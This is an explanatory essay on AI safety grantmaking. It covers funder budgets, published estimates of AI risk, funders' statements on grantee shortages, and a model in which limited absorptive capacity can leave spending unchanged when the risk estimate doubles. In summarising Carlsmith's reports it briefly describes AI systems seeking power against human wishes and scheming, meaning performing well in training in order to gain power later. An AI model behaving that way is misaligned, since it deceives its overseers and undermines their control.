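# What limits AI safety grantmaking: the supply of fundable people and projects, or the estimated risk

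## How a risk estimate is supposed to affect a grant budget

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended and humans lose control of them. Companies and governments pay for some of this work. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest, including independent research groups, policy institutes, and fellowships for people entering the field. These donors give largely because they think AI could do enormous harm, so one would expect them to give more when they think the harm is more likely. But there are several steps between a donor's risk estimate and a grant, and spending can stall at any of them.

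### Who pays, and how much

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of funders kept by Manifund, a platform for small public grants. Staff means full-time equivalents working on AI safety, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
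| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | ~$15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | ~$10M | 2 |
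| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for more than half of the 2026 column. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, although Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit particularly interested in AI misuse and conflict between AI systems, and Astralis pools donors' money for work in Europe and Asia.

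The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but some of that money appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also pays some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund's compiler thinks the repeats are too small to change the overall picture, which seems right, since most of the affected rows are small.

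The bigger uncertainty is in the large rows, whose figures are useful for little more than judging scale. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving adds up two incomplete public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) instead counts the organisation's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building, which total $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from at least $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June; by November it had still not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The July edition, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, had estimated Longview's total for the year by doubling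 a half-year change in a running total, which gives about $350 million.

The thirteen rows represent fewer than thirteen independent opinions about the risk, because some of the funders share donors. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient Giving's money and also put up $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put up the other $34 million, and both men are also funding Lightcone Commons. A large part of the total could therefore change if a handful of people changed their minds. The July *AI safety funder bulletin* also noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. So most of the growth came from donors who had accepted the basic worry years earlier,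 though they may have since come to think the danger larger or closer.

### From an estimate to a grant

Coefficient Giving's history gives a fair idea of the usual order of steps. In 2015 its staff, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a "shallow investigation" meant to decide whether the field merited a longer look. The investigation covered what the problem was, what a philanthropist could do about it, and who was already working on it. Few people were working on it at the time. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers, and two specialist institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each ran on about $1 million a year. The staff said they looked into the subject because of the high stakes and the lack of philanthropic attention.

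Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 the organisation put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That estimate is about timelines, or when a funder believes such AI will arrive. The funder's risk belief, usually written as p, is a separate estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A funder could expect transformative AI soon and think it will probably be harmless, or expect it much later and think it will probably be fatal.

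Once a funder has some view of both, it decides whether to enter the field. It then needs a budget and a funding bar, which is the lowest expected good per dollar at which it will make a grant. The two depend on each other. A foundation with a dozen causes, such as Coefficient Giving, could always spend its next dollar elsewhere, so it wants the least valuable dollar it expects to spend on each cause to do about as much good as the alternatives.

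The good that a safety grant does is roughly the probability of catastrophe (p), times the share of that probability the grant removes, times how bad the catastrophe would be. For example, a hypothetical $1 million grant that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by five in a million if p is 5%, and by ten in a million if p is 10%. Raising the estimate of p from 5% to 10% therefore doubles the estimated value of every grant of this kind, even though the work is the same, and some proposals that had seemed too weak to fund become worth funding.

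The funder then has to find grantees. It can wait for applications or do active grantmaking, which means spotting a gap and recruiting someone to fill it. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. In September 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund works mainly from applications, which twelve part-time recommenders assessed in its 2026 main round. Assessment can be quick for small grants. BlueDot takes about five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000.

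Real funders do not follow these steps in order. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in that main round but recommended $63 million. The estimate for Lightcone Commons, a new grant round built on a similar process, rose from $15–25 million to about $45 million by November. A second donor had joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its increase cannot be attributed entirely to better applicants, but both budgets were still changing after the search had begun.

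### Where the money can stop

Spending can get stuck in four places: belief, money, grantmaking staff and grantees.

A donor's risk estimate comes first, because a donor who thinks the risk is negligible won't fund AI safety, however good the applicants are. For small funders, the obvious limit is money. In its first round, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, had $1 million to give away. Reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 received grants of about $30,000 each, so a larger budget could have funded more of the endorsed projects.

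Large funders describe a different problem, a shortage of grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over several years, but most of that capital is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet opportunities. The post estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Because it is a recruitment advertisement, it is likely to emphasise the job's importance. But if it is even roughly right, the donors are already convinced of the risk and have the money, and they lack staff time. The last possibility is that donors are willing and staff have time, but too few people or organisations can do the work well. Berger and Oehlsen write of "a severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck"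 in the field.

At any given time, one of these limits, called the binding constraint, sets the total amount spent on grants. Only relaxing that limit raises the total. For example, a driving school with five cars and two instructors can give more lessons if it hires a third instructor, but not if it buys a sixth car. Once it has more instructors than cars, the cars become the binding constraint. In grantmaking, the constraint can shift in the same way from grantees to staff, or from staff to money.

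Now suppose a donor offers the school a large sum to spend this month. Some of it can go on recruiting and training those three instructors. Beyond that, it would pay for instructors with no car to teach in, or for people who teach badly. The school's absorptive capacity is the amount it can use before that happens. For AI safety, absorptive capacity is the amount of money the field can take in a given period and still use well enough to meet the funder's standard. It depends on both the period and the standard. Over a year the school could buy more cars too, and it could absorb more money at once if the donor did not mind mediocre lessons.

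### The reports that tried to estimate the risk

From 2020 onwards, Open Philanthropy's staff put a great deal of effort into the first step, the estimate. Its October 2024 reading list collects the results. To estimate timelines, Ajeya Cotra (2020) asked how much computing power it might take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it, while Tom Davidson (2021) worked from the record of other technologies. Joe Carlsmith wrote about catastrophe. According to the list's disclaimer, the organisation has no institutional view on AI and its staff often disagree, so there was no official value of p to use in a budget.

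Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks conferring real power, make plans, and understand what power would bring them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
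3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

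The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for routes to the same end that do not fit the six claims. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he used low and high guesses for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no upper figure and left the six original probabilities in place.

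Both numbers are historical and should not be treated as current forecasts. They also cover only the risk from AI systems that seek power against human wishes, and leave out other risks, such as people using AI to seize power. Carlsmith expressly set aside the question of what anyone could do to lower the risk, so a grantmaker who accepted his estimate exactly would still have to work out how much of the risk a given grant removes.

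Carlsmith's later estimate, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), covers a different risk from his first, though it is easy to misread as an update. He put the probability at about 25% that an AI would perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. The estimate assumes that developers use baseline training methods to produce a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans. It does not cover whether the model would succeed, and Carlsmith thought fairly simple changes to training might lower the probability of scheming.

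At least one funder has said that better estimates of AI risk would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead wrote this in 2022 when announcing a prize competition for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour across the economy, arrived by 2070. He offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, because he thought large changes would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) revived the idea, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on much the same questions.

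Beckstead's thresholds are about half his estimate and a little over twice it. Carlsmith's estimate had at least doubled in the thirteen months before May 2022. Suppose a funder had believed Carlsmith both times and had run its grantmaking in the order set out above. What would happen to its budget if p doubled?

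## What funders have said about the shortage of grantees

Doubling the estimated risk would raise what a funder spends only if the old estimate had been limiting its spending. Several AI safety funders have said that they already took the risk seriously and that their spending was limited by a shortage of good work to fund. Some lacked researchers, some lacked people to found organisations, and one lacked clear ideas about what would help.

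### 2016 to 2021

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. He called it a larger bet than the organisation was making on its other causes, but it would mainly commit senior staff time, which he described as scarcer than money. He wasn't sure the staff would find any very large funding opportunities that year.

The field was tiny then. A few organisations worked on the risks, and Karnofsky thought some of them could use a good deal more money, but their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Leading researchers had little professional incentive to take up the subject. His remark was a guess about a single year, made at the start of the search, and he hoped to lay the groundwork for bigger grants later.

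Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. In late 2020, after five years of grants, he wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that yearly spending varied widely, depending on staff time and especially on which opportunities turned up. He wrote more about how often he couldn't tell which goals were worth funding. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might calm international politics by making everyone richer but might also leave less time to prepare.

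Muehlhauser used an example to show how much this kind of doubt can reduce a grant's expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. Now suppose a second grant has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it produces half as much expected benefit per dollar, which can put it below the funding bar. A funder with this kind of doubt could have plenty of capable applicants and still not know what work to fund.

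At the end of January 2021, Linda Linsefors asked Ajeya Cotra why so few AI safety people and projects were getting money, and whether the cause was a lack of funds or something to do with evaluation and trust. Cotra had written Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on AI timelines. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) warned that she was speculating, since she did research and made few grants herself. She thought her colleagues would most want to fund a fairly senior person with a strong record who could manage or mentor several beginners, such as a new professor with students. Each such grant adds people who may later train others, so the field can grow exponentially.

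Cotra also said that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers generally avoided taking on large numbers of early-career applications, because assessing one person takes a lot of work and the resulting grant is often small. They preferred to leave these applications to organisations such as EA Funds, which runs several small grant programmes. Some of the people Linsefors had in mind may therefore have gone without money because no grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, considered them.

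The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds programmes, soon reported the opposite problem. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, its chair, Asya Bergal (2021), expected to support 20 to 30 of the 129 applications in that round, at a cost of $1.5–2 million. That was three to four times what the fund had spent in any of its previous five rounds. She had earlier guessed that the fund could use $2 million over the year, but now thought $4–8 million was plausible without lowering its bar. She attributed the rise mostly to the number of applications, as their average quality had changed little. Her colleague Jonas Vollmer added that the fund had advertised more and had encouraged promising people to apply. At this small scale, looking harder for grantees seems to have produced more of them within one round.

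Muehlhauser's own problem had not gone away. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, gave the fullest statement of the shortage that any funder has made, while stressing that the views were his alone. Since about 2015, he wrote, the governance programme had "struggled to find high-ROI grantmaking opportunities", meaning grants with a high return on investment, that would let it spend as quickly as it wanted. He blamed three bottlenecks:

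- **People.** The programme rested on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves mainly longtermist, and fewer still had the skills and interest for AI governance.
- **Goals.** He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues, and they agreed on very little, including whether faster AI progress would make catastrophe more or less likely.
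- **Research questions.** More research might have clarified the goals, but he found it hard to define projects that would help if the researchers did not themselves approach the subject as longtermists.

Most of his grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism. He could have funded many more of them if his goals had been clearer, because they would only have needed to be good at pursuing those goals. His lack of clear goals therefore caused at least part of his shortage of people, since it made him rely on those who could work out for themselves what would help in the long run, and there were hardly any.

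Karnofsky made a similar complaint that year when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He said a lot of what held Open Philanthropy back was that "so few people see the world the way we do". He had just written a series of essays explaining that worldview, partly because he had nowhere to send people who wanted to understand it.

### The Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund, the next large funder, set out to test whether money and publicity could bring in new people. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding opportunities it found. It covered several causes besides AI and particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

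Four months later, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling $20 million. The fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and staff funded 69 of them, or 4%. That percentage is a poor guide to the quality of AI safety applicants, because most of the applications had little to do with the fund's aims and the acceptance rate was much higher for the relevant ones.

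The staff had hoped to attract founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk but had never worked on it. Few came forward, and most of the interesting applications came from people already working on these problems or involved in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The call also failed to attract the kind of ambitious projects the staff wanted, which would start small and expand once they had shown results. Some applicants instead asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset.

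One reader of the update, Locke_USA, doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable plan. Another, Minh Nguyen, hadn't heard of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed, despite having links to both effective altruism and the cryptocurrency world. These are fair objections. A short, highly publicized call brought in few new founders, but a year of patient recruiting might have gone better.

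The fund's other trial, regranting, gives more reason to doubt that good candidates were scarce. Beckstead and his colleagues gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and let them look for grantees among the people they knew. By mid-June these regrantors had made 168 grants. They made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. The staff thought a majority of the regrants were opportunities they would otherwise have missed, and that they were about as good as the fund's other grants. The staff were judging their own experiment at an early stage, but the regrantors had clearly found people whom a small central team had not.

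However, they did not find many ways to spend large sums. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000, and those 110 totalled about $2 million. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million total. A funder with $100 million to spend could support another hundred promising students and use little of the money, whereas finding ten more people able to run an organisation would let it spend much more. Large funders could therefore be right that they lacked places to put their money, even while many good individuals went unfunded.

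### After the Future Fund

In September 2023, after FTX's collapse, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) said it was "unusually funding-constrained right now" and asked for donations.

Open Philanthropy still had trouble finding strong technical projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, replied to a critic who said the organisation gave surprisingly little to technical work. His comment is undated, but he wrote it after Cotra had moved into grantmaking and before the organisation changed its name in November 2025. Favaloro agreed with much of the criticism and said that a lack of grantmaking staff had held the work back over the previous year or two. He added that when he and his colleagues had tried to find out what they were missing, they had been "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" technical grants they found. By shovel-ready he presumably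 meant projects that could start as soon as they were funded.

The most recent statement describes a different shortage from Muehlhauser's. In September 2026 the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, goals worth funding had become easier to find in the five years since Muehlhauser described that difficulty. Very large funding opportunities had also appeared. The same announcement included a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving had ever made for global catastrophic risks dated from that year.

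The 2026 remark is only part of the organisation's explanation of what limited its spending. Its author also named staff time as the main limit, as Coefficient Giving (2026) had that spring in a hiring post describing its teams as "acutely capacity-constrained". The author expected to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the most important bets.

| When | Speaker | What was scarce | Occasion |
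|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | Very large opportunities; senior staff time | Announcing a new priority |
| Late 2020 | Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | Clear goals | Explaining past grants |
| February 2021 | Cotra | Senior people who can mentor (implied) | Answering questions |
| March–April 2021 | Bergal | Money; mentors | Asking for donations |
| 2021 | Muehlhauser | Longtermists, clear goals, well-defined research | Giving career advice |
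| 2021 | Karnofsky, to 80,000 Hours | People who share the worldview | Discussing his essays |
| Mid-2022 | Beckstead and colleagues | Founders; projects that can grow | Reporting on a trial |
| September 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Money | Asking for donations |
| Before November 2025 | Favaloro | Grantmaking staff; excellent, ready technical projects | Answering a critic |
| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving | People to work on projects; grantmaking staff | Announcing grants and recruiting |

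### What they said about the risk

None of these funders said the size of the risk was irrelevant. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was negligible, AI would still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority that year. He was much less sure about the danger itself. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, and he could imagine changing his mind significantly within a year. He went ahead without knowing how big the risk was because the stakes were so high that even a fairly low probability would matter.

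Five years later, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised the argument that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century in history might justify many of the same decisions. He said he wasn't sure it would, and that his colleagues were acting on a much higher probability. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy's priorities would change if transformative AI were likely by 2032 rather than 2050, and that the staff were running projects that might persuade them of much shorter timelines.

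These remarks are mostly about when transformative AI will come and how much it will matter. They give little idea of what the speakers would have done if they had doubled their estimate of p but kept the same timelines. The clearest statement on that point is still Beckstead's 2022 prize announcement, with its thresholds of 7% and 35%. It came out a few months after he and his colleagues had reported a disappointing supply of founders. Beckstead evidently saw no conflict between the two positions, and there need not be one, because a fund can be short of founders at its current estimate of the risk and still expect to redirect its money if that estimate changes a lot.

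### How far to believe them

These claims call for some caution because, as the table's last column shows, funders reported a shortage of money when they were asking for donations and a shortage of people when they were recruiting or giving career advice. The claims may still be true, since a funder short of people would naturally try to recruit some. Both kinds of claim can also be true at once, because funds differ in size. In 2021 the top of Bergal's range for a year's spending was $8 million, while the FTX Future Fund started from a minimum of $100 million the following year. The smaller fund could run out of money with good applicants still waiting, and the larger one could run out of applicants first.

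I'd-rather-not-say-this admissions deserve more weight.

Favaloro mentioned the lack of ready projects while conceding a critic's point about his own organisation, and Beckstead and colleagues were reporting that their own open call had gone worse than they expected. Neither had much to gain by saying so. The general claim that good grantees are rare is more comfortable for a wealthy funder, because it attributes unspent money to a problem with the field.

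Outsiders also tended to repeat a stronger claim than the funders had made. A commenter called xccf, replying to Bergal, said they kept hearing that there was "plenty of money for AI safety". But Muehlhauser had written only about governance, Favaloro had written only about technical grants, and Cotra had called her answer speculation.

Even the careful versions of this claim depend on a standard that outsiders could not fully see. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that by a shortage of good opportunities he meant a shortage of grants above Open Philanthropy's funding bar. The organisation could save whatever it did not spend. It was still working out where to set the bar for longtermist grants and had published little about it, so outsiders could not check whether a rejected proposal fell below it. The shortage was an honest judgement by experienced people, and it already included an estimate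 of the danger, because the benefit of a safety grant depends on p.

### The people who were turned down

In the same exchange, xccf asked what the roughly 80% of applicants whom the Long-Term Future Fund rejected should conclude. If the fund refuses a grant that would pay someone a certain hourly wage, it apparently thinks the work is worth less than that wage. An applicant who could earn the same wage elsewhere would then do more good by taking an ordinary job and donating the money. xccf argued that if the fund's managers would be sorry to see rejected applicants do this, the fund could use more money than they were admitting.

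Bergal replied that rejecting one proposal was not a judgment of the person, and that many applicants could come back with something she would be more excited to fund. When xccf asked why not help them do so, she said it would take a lot of the managers' time, because small changes would rarely be enough and someone would have to suggest new projects or consider whether a career change made sense. She wrote that there were probably lots of people who could do useful work, but that they needed direction the community had no capacity to give.

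Bergal conceded much of the critics' case by acknowledging that capable people were going unfunded. She and xccf disagreed about whether funding them anyway would help. xccf wanted to fund anyone above a certain level of talent, arguing that people who propose independent projects need less supervision and that funders are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Even academic reviewers, who can read the finished paper, have rejected research that later won Nobel Prizes. Bergal answered that she did give talent a lot of weight, but that poor work does particular damage in a young field because it looks amateurish to able newcomers, who then go elsewhere. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which mainstream science has never taken seriously.

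Neither argument settles much. The Nobel cases show that reviewers sometimes miss excellent work, but not that rejected proposals are usually good. Cryonics is only one field, and it might have failed to win over scientists no matter how good its early research was.

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) complained that the fund invited applications for policy projects but almost never funded them, especially new ones. The author had received a policy grant from the fund in 2019 and could find very few others in its public reports. A funder who fears that policy work may backfire has a reason to be cautious, as Muehlhauser's arithmetic shows. But people who see similar projects rejected may stop applying, and the funder will then receive fewer good policy proposals.

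What funders saw also depended on where people applied. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, Bergal later wrote that the fund had been the only funder open to any kind of proposal at any time, which gave it access to opportunities other funders did not have. A large funder that mostly avoided early-career applications had little basis for judging how many good ones there were.

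A funder could find out more by following up the people it rejects. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the update by Beckstead and colleagues, suggested scoring applications and then, a few years later, comparing projects just above the cut-off with those just below it. He also suggested approving some grants at random. If the rejected projects that went ahead anyway did badly, the claim of a shortage would look much stronger. FTX's bankruptcy ended the Future Fund before it could try anything like this. Favaloro's attempt to learn what Open Philanthropy was missing is the closest to such a check in the later statements, but he gave no figures and did not explain how his team had looked.

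## Why a doubled risk estimate can leave the budget unchanged

If a funder runs out of good grants before it runs out of money, doubling its estimate of the risk will double the value it places on each grant but won't give it any more grants to make. Its total spending may then stay the same. Whether it does depends on how high the original estimate was, and a simple model gives the threshold.

### The funder's choice

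Suppose a funder has to choose a sum, x, to spend on AI safety this year. It wants to make the following as large as possible:

pV ln(1 + x/k) − λx, with x no larger than C

The first part is the good the grants do, and the second is the good the same money would have done elsewhere. The table defines the symbols and gives them invented values, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
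|---|---|---|
| p | The funder's probability of an AI catastrophe | 1% to 10% |
| V | How much good safety spending could do if the catastrophe were otherwise certain | $4,000M |
| k | What others already spend in the field | $20M |
| λ | The good a dollar would do elsewhere | 1 |
| C | Absorptive capacity, the most this funder can spend at its standard | $150M |

Setting λ to 1 measures good in dollars, so $1 million of good is whatever $1 million would achieve in its next-best use. V combines how bad the catastrophe would be with how much grants can reduce the risk. Four billion dollars would be far too low a value for the catastrophe itself, but grants can remove only a small part of the risk. Because p and V appear only as a product, a funder that halves its estimate of what grants can achieve should change its budget exactly as if it had halved p.

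The natural logarithm, ln, makes returns diminish. The field starts with $20 million from others, so this funder's first $20 million doubles the total. The next doubling takes $40 million and the one after that takes $80 million. Each doubling is worth the same amount, pV × ln 2, or about $139 million if p is 5%. A fourth doubling would cost $160 million, more than it is worth, although the first part of it would still be worth more than it costs.

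### Spending without a limit

Ignore C for the moment. The funder should keep spending until the next dollar does only as much good in AI safety as it would elsewhere. When x has already gone out, the next dollar does pV/(k + x) of good, which is the derivative of the first part of the formula. Elsewhere it would do λ. Setting the two equal gives

pV/(k + x) = λ, so the best x is pV/λ − k

If the result is negative, the funder should spend nothing. In the example, this happens when p is below 0.5%, because even the first dollar would do more good elsewhere.

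With the invented numbers, the best budget x, in millions of dollars, is 4,000p − 20. That is $20 million if p is 1%, $180 million if p is 5% and $380 million if p is 10%. Raising p from 5% to 10% slightly more than doubles the budget because the same $20 million from other donors is subtracted in both cases. Total funding in the field, including those donors, exactly doubles from $200 million to $400 million.

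This is the ordinary expectation about risk and giving, and it is correct as long as the field can use the money.

### Spending with a limit

Now bring back the $150 million limit. A funder that would like to spend less than this is unaffected. A funder that would like to spend more has to stop at C, where the next dollar would still have done more good in AI safety than elsewhere, if only there had been something to spend it on. This happens whenever pV/(k + C) is greater than λ. Rearranging gives the threshold:

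p₀ = λ(C + k)/V = (150 + 20)/4,000 = 4.25%

For every p above 4.25%, the funder spends $150 million.

| p | Best spending without the limit | Best spending with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $20M | $20M |
| 2% | $60M | $60M |
| 3% | $100M | $100M |
| 4.25% | $150M | $150M |
| 5% | $180M | $150M |
| 6% | $220M | $150M |
| 10% | $380M | $150M |

In the table, the effect of doubling p depends on its starting value. Going from 1% to 2% triples the budget. Going from 3% to 6% raises it by half, because the funder reaches the limit before p gets to 6%. Going from 5% to 10%, roughly the change in Carlsmith's published estimate, leaves it unchanged. Two funders whose estimates differ by a factor of two could therefore have the same budget, and an outsider could not work out either one's p from its spending.

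The threshold rises as the field grows. If C rose to $380 million, p₀ would be 10%, and a funder that believed 5% would spend $180 million while one that believed 10% would spend $380 million. Only then would their existing disagreement affect how much they spend. So changes in p leave the budget unchanged only while the shortage of grantees lasts. A higher p also makes extra capacity more valuable, which gives a funder at the limit a reason to pay for training and recruitment.

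The model treats C as known, but in practice C depends on the funding bar, and a change in p can alter which grants meet that bar.

### Why economists recommend so much more

Economists who have asked how much whole countries should spend on reducing AI risk have reached very large figures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. His main calculation assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction about ten years away, half of which spending could in principle remove, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

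For modest levels of spending, Jones's solution has almost the same form as pV/λ − k. The share of GDP to spend is roughly what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, minus a constant that is larger when spending is less effective. With a risk of 0.5%, this approximation gives 30% minus 20%, or 10% of GDP, while the exact answer is 8.3%. The country in his model also spends nothing if the risk is low enough, such as 0.1% with his other assumptions unchanged. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main inputs. In a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero.

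Jones's model has no equivalent of C. A country can spend 15.8% of its GDP on AI safety in the first year, with no penalty except diminishing returns. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Nobody has measured this share, so he also tries values from almost nothing to 99%. Even 1% of American GDP, which he thinks most of his scenarios justify spending, would be around $290 billion a year, more than 150 times the roughly $1.85 billion that the main philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026.

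Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. They use a risk of about 1% to represent the estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher whose estimates are among the lowest of any expert's. Even at that level, they find that a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". Jones told his business school's publication (Stanford GSB, 2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

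These results concern willingness to pay, so a funder short of grantees could accept all of them. They also help explain why the risk estimate, p, might have little effect on total spending. If society would pay a hundred times what the field can use, halving p means it would still pay about fifty times what the field can use. The gap is smaller for a philanthropist. Jones weighs safety spending against ordinary American consumption, but a foundation with good opportunities in, say, global health gives up more with each dollar, so it has a higher λ and therefore a higher p₀.

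### What it is worth to know p better

A funder could pay for research into the risk before setting its budget. It should pay at most the value of information, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines as the expected value of the best plan that can use the information, minus the expected value of the best plan that cannot. This value is never negative, because the funder can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the best budget is the same whatever the research finds.

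Free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and it makes the decision better if there is some chance of learning that the original choice was a mistake. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces this theorem to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, although most philosophers credit I. J. Good's 1967 version. Pettigrew also retells an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a businessman wonders whether to wait for the result of a presidential election before buying some property. He realises that he would buy whichever candidate won, so he may as well buy now and would have no reason to pay for an early look at the result.

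Take a funder that expects research to show p to be either 5% or 10%, with equal chance. Until the research is done, it should act as if p were 7.5%, because the good its grants do is proportional to p and only the average matters. With no limit on spending, the calculation in millions of dollars is:

| | Best x | Good done, minus money spent |
|---|---|---|
| No research, p averages 7.5% | 280 | 300 × ln 15 − 280 = 532.4 |
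| Research shows 5% | 180 | 200 × ln 10 − 180 = 280.5 |
| Research shows 10% | 380 | 400 × ln 20 − 380 = 818.3 |

The last two results average 549.4, so the research improves the expected outcome by 549.4 − 532.4 = 17.0. The funder should therefore be willing to pay up to about $17 million for it.

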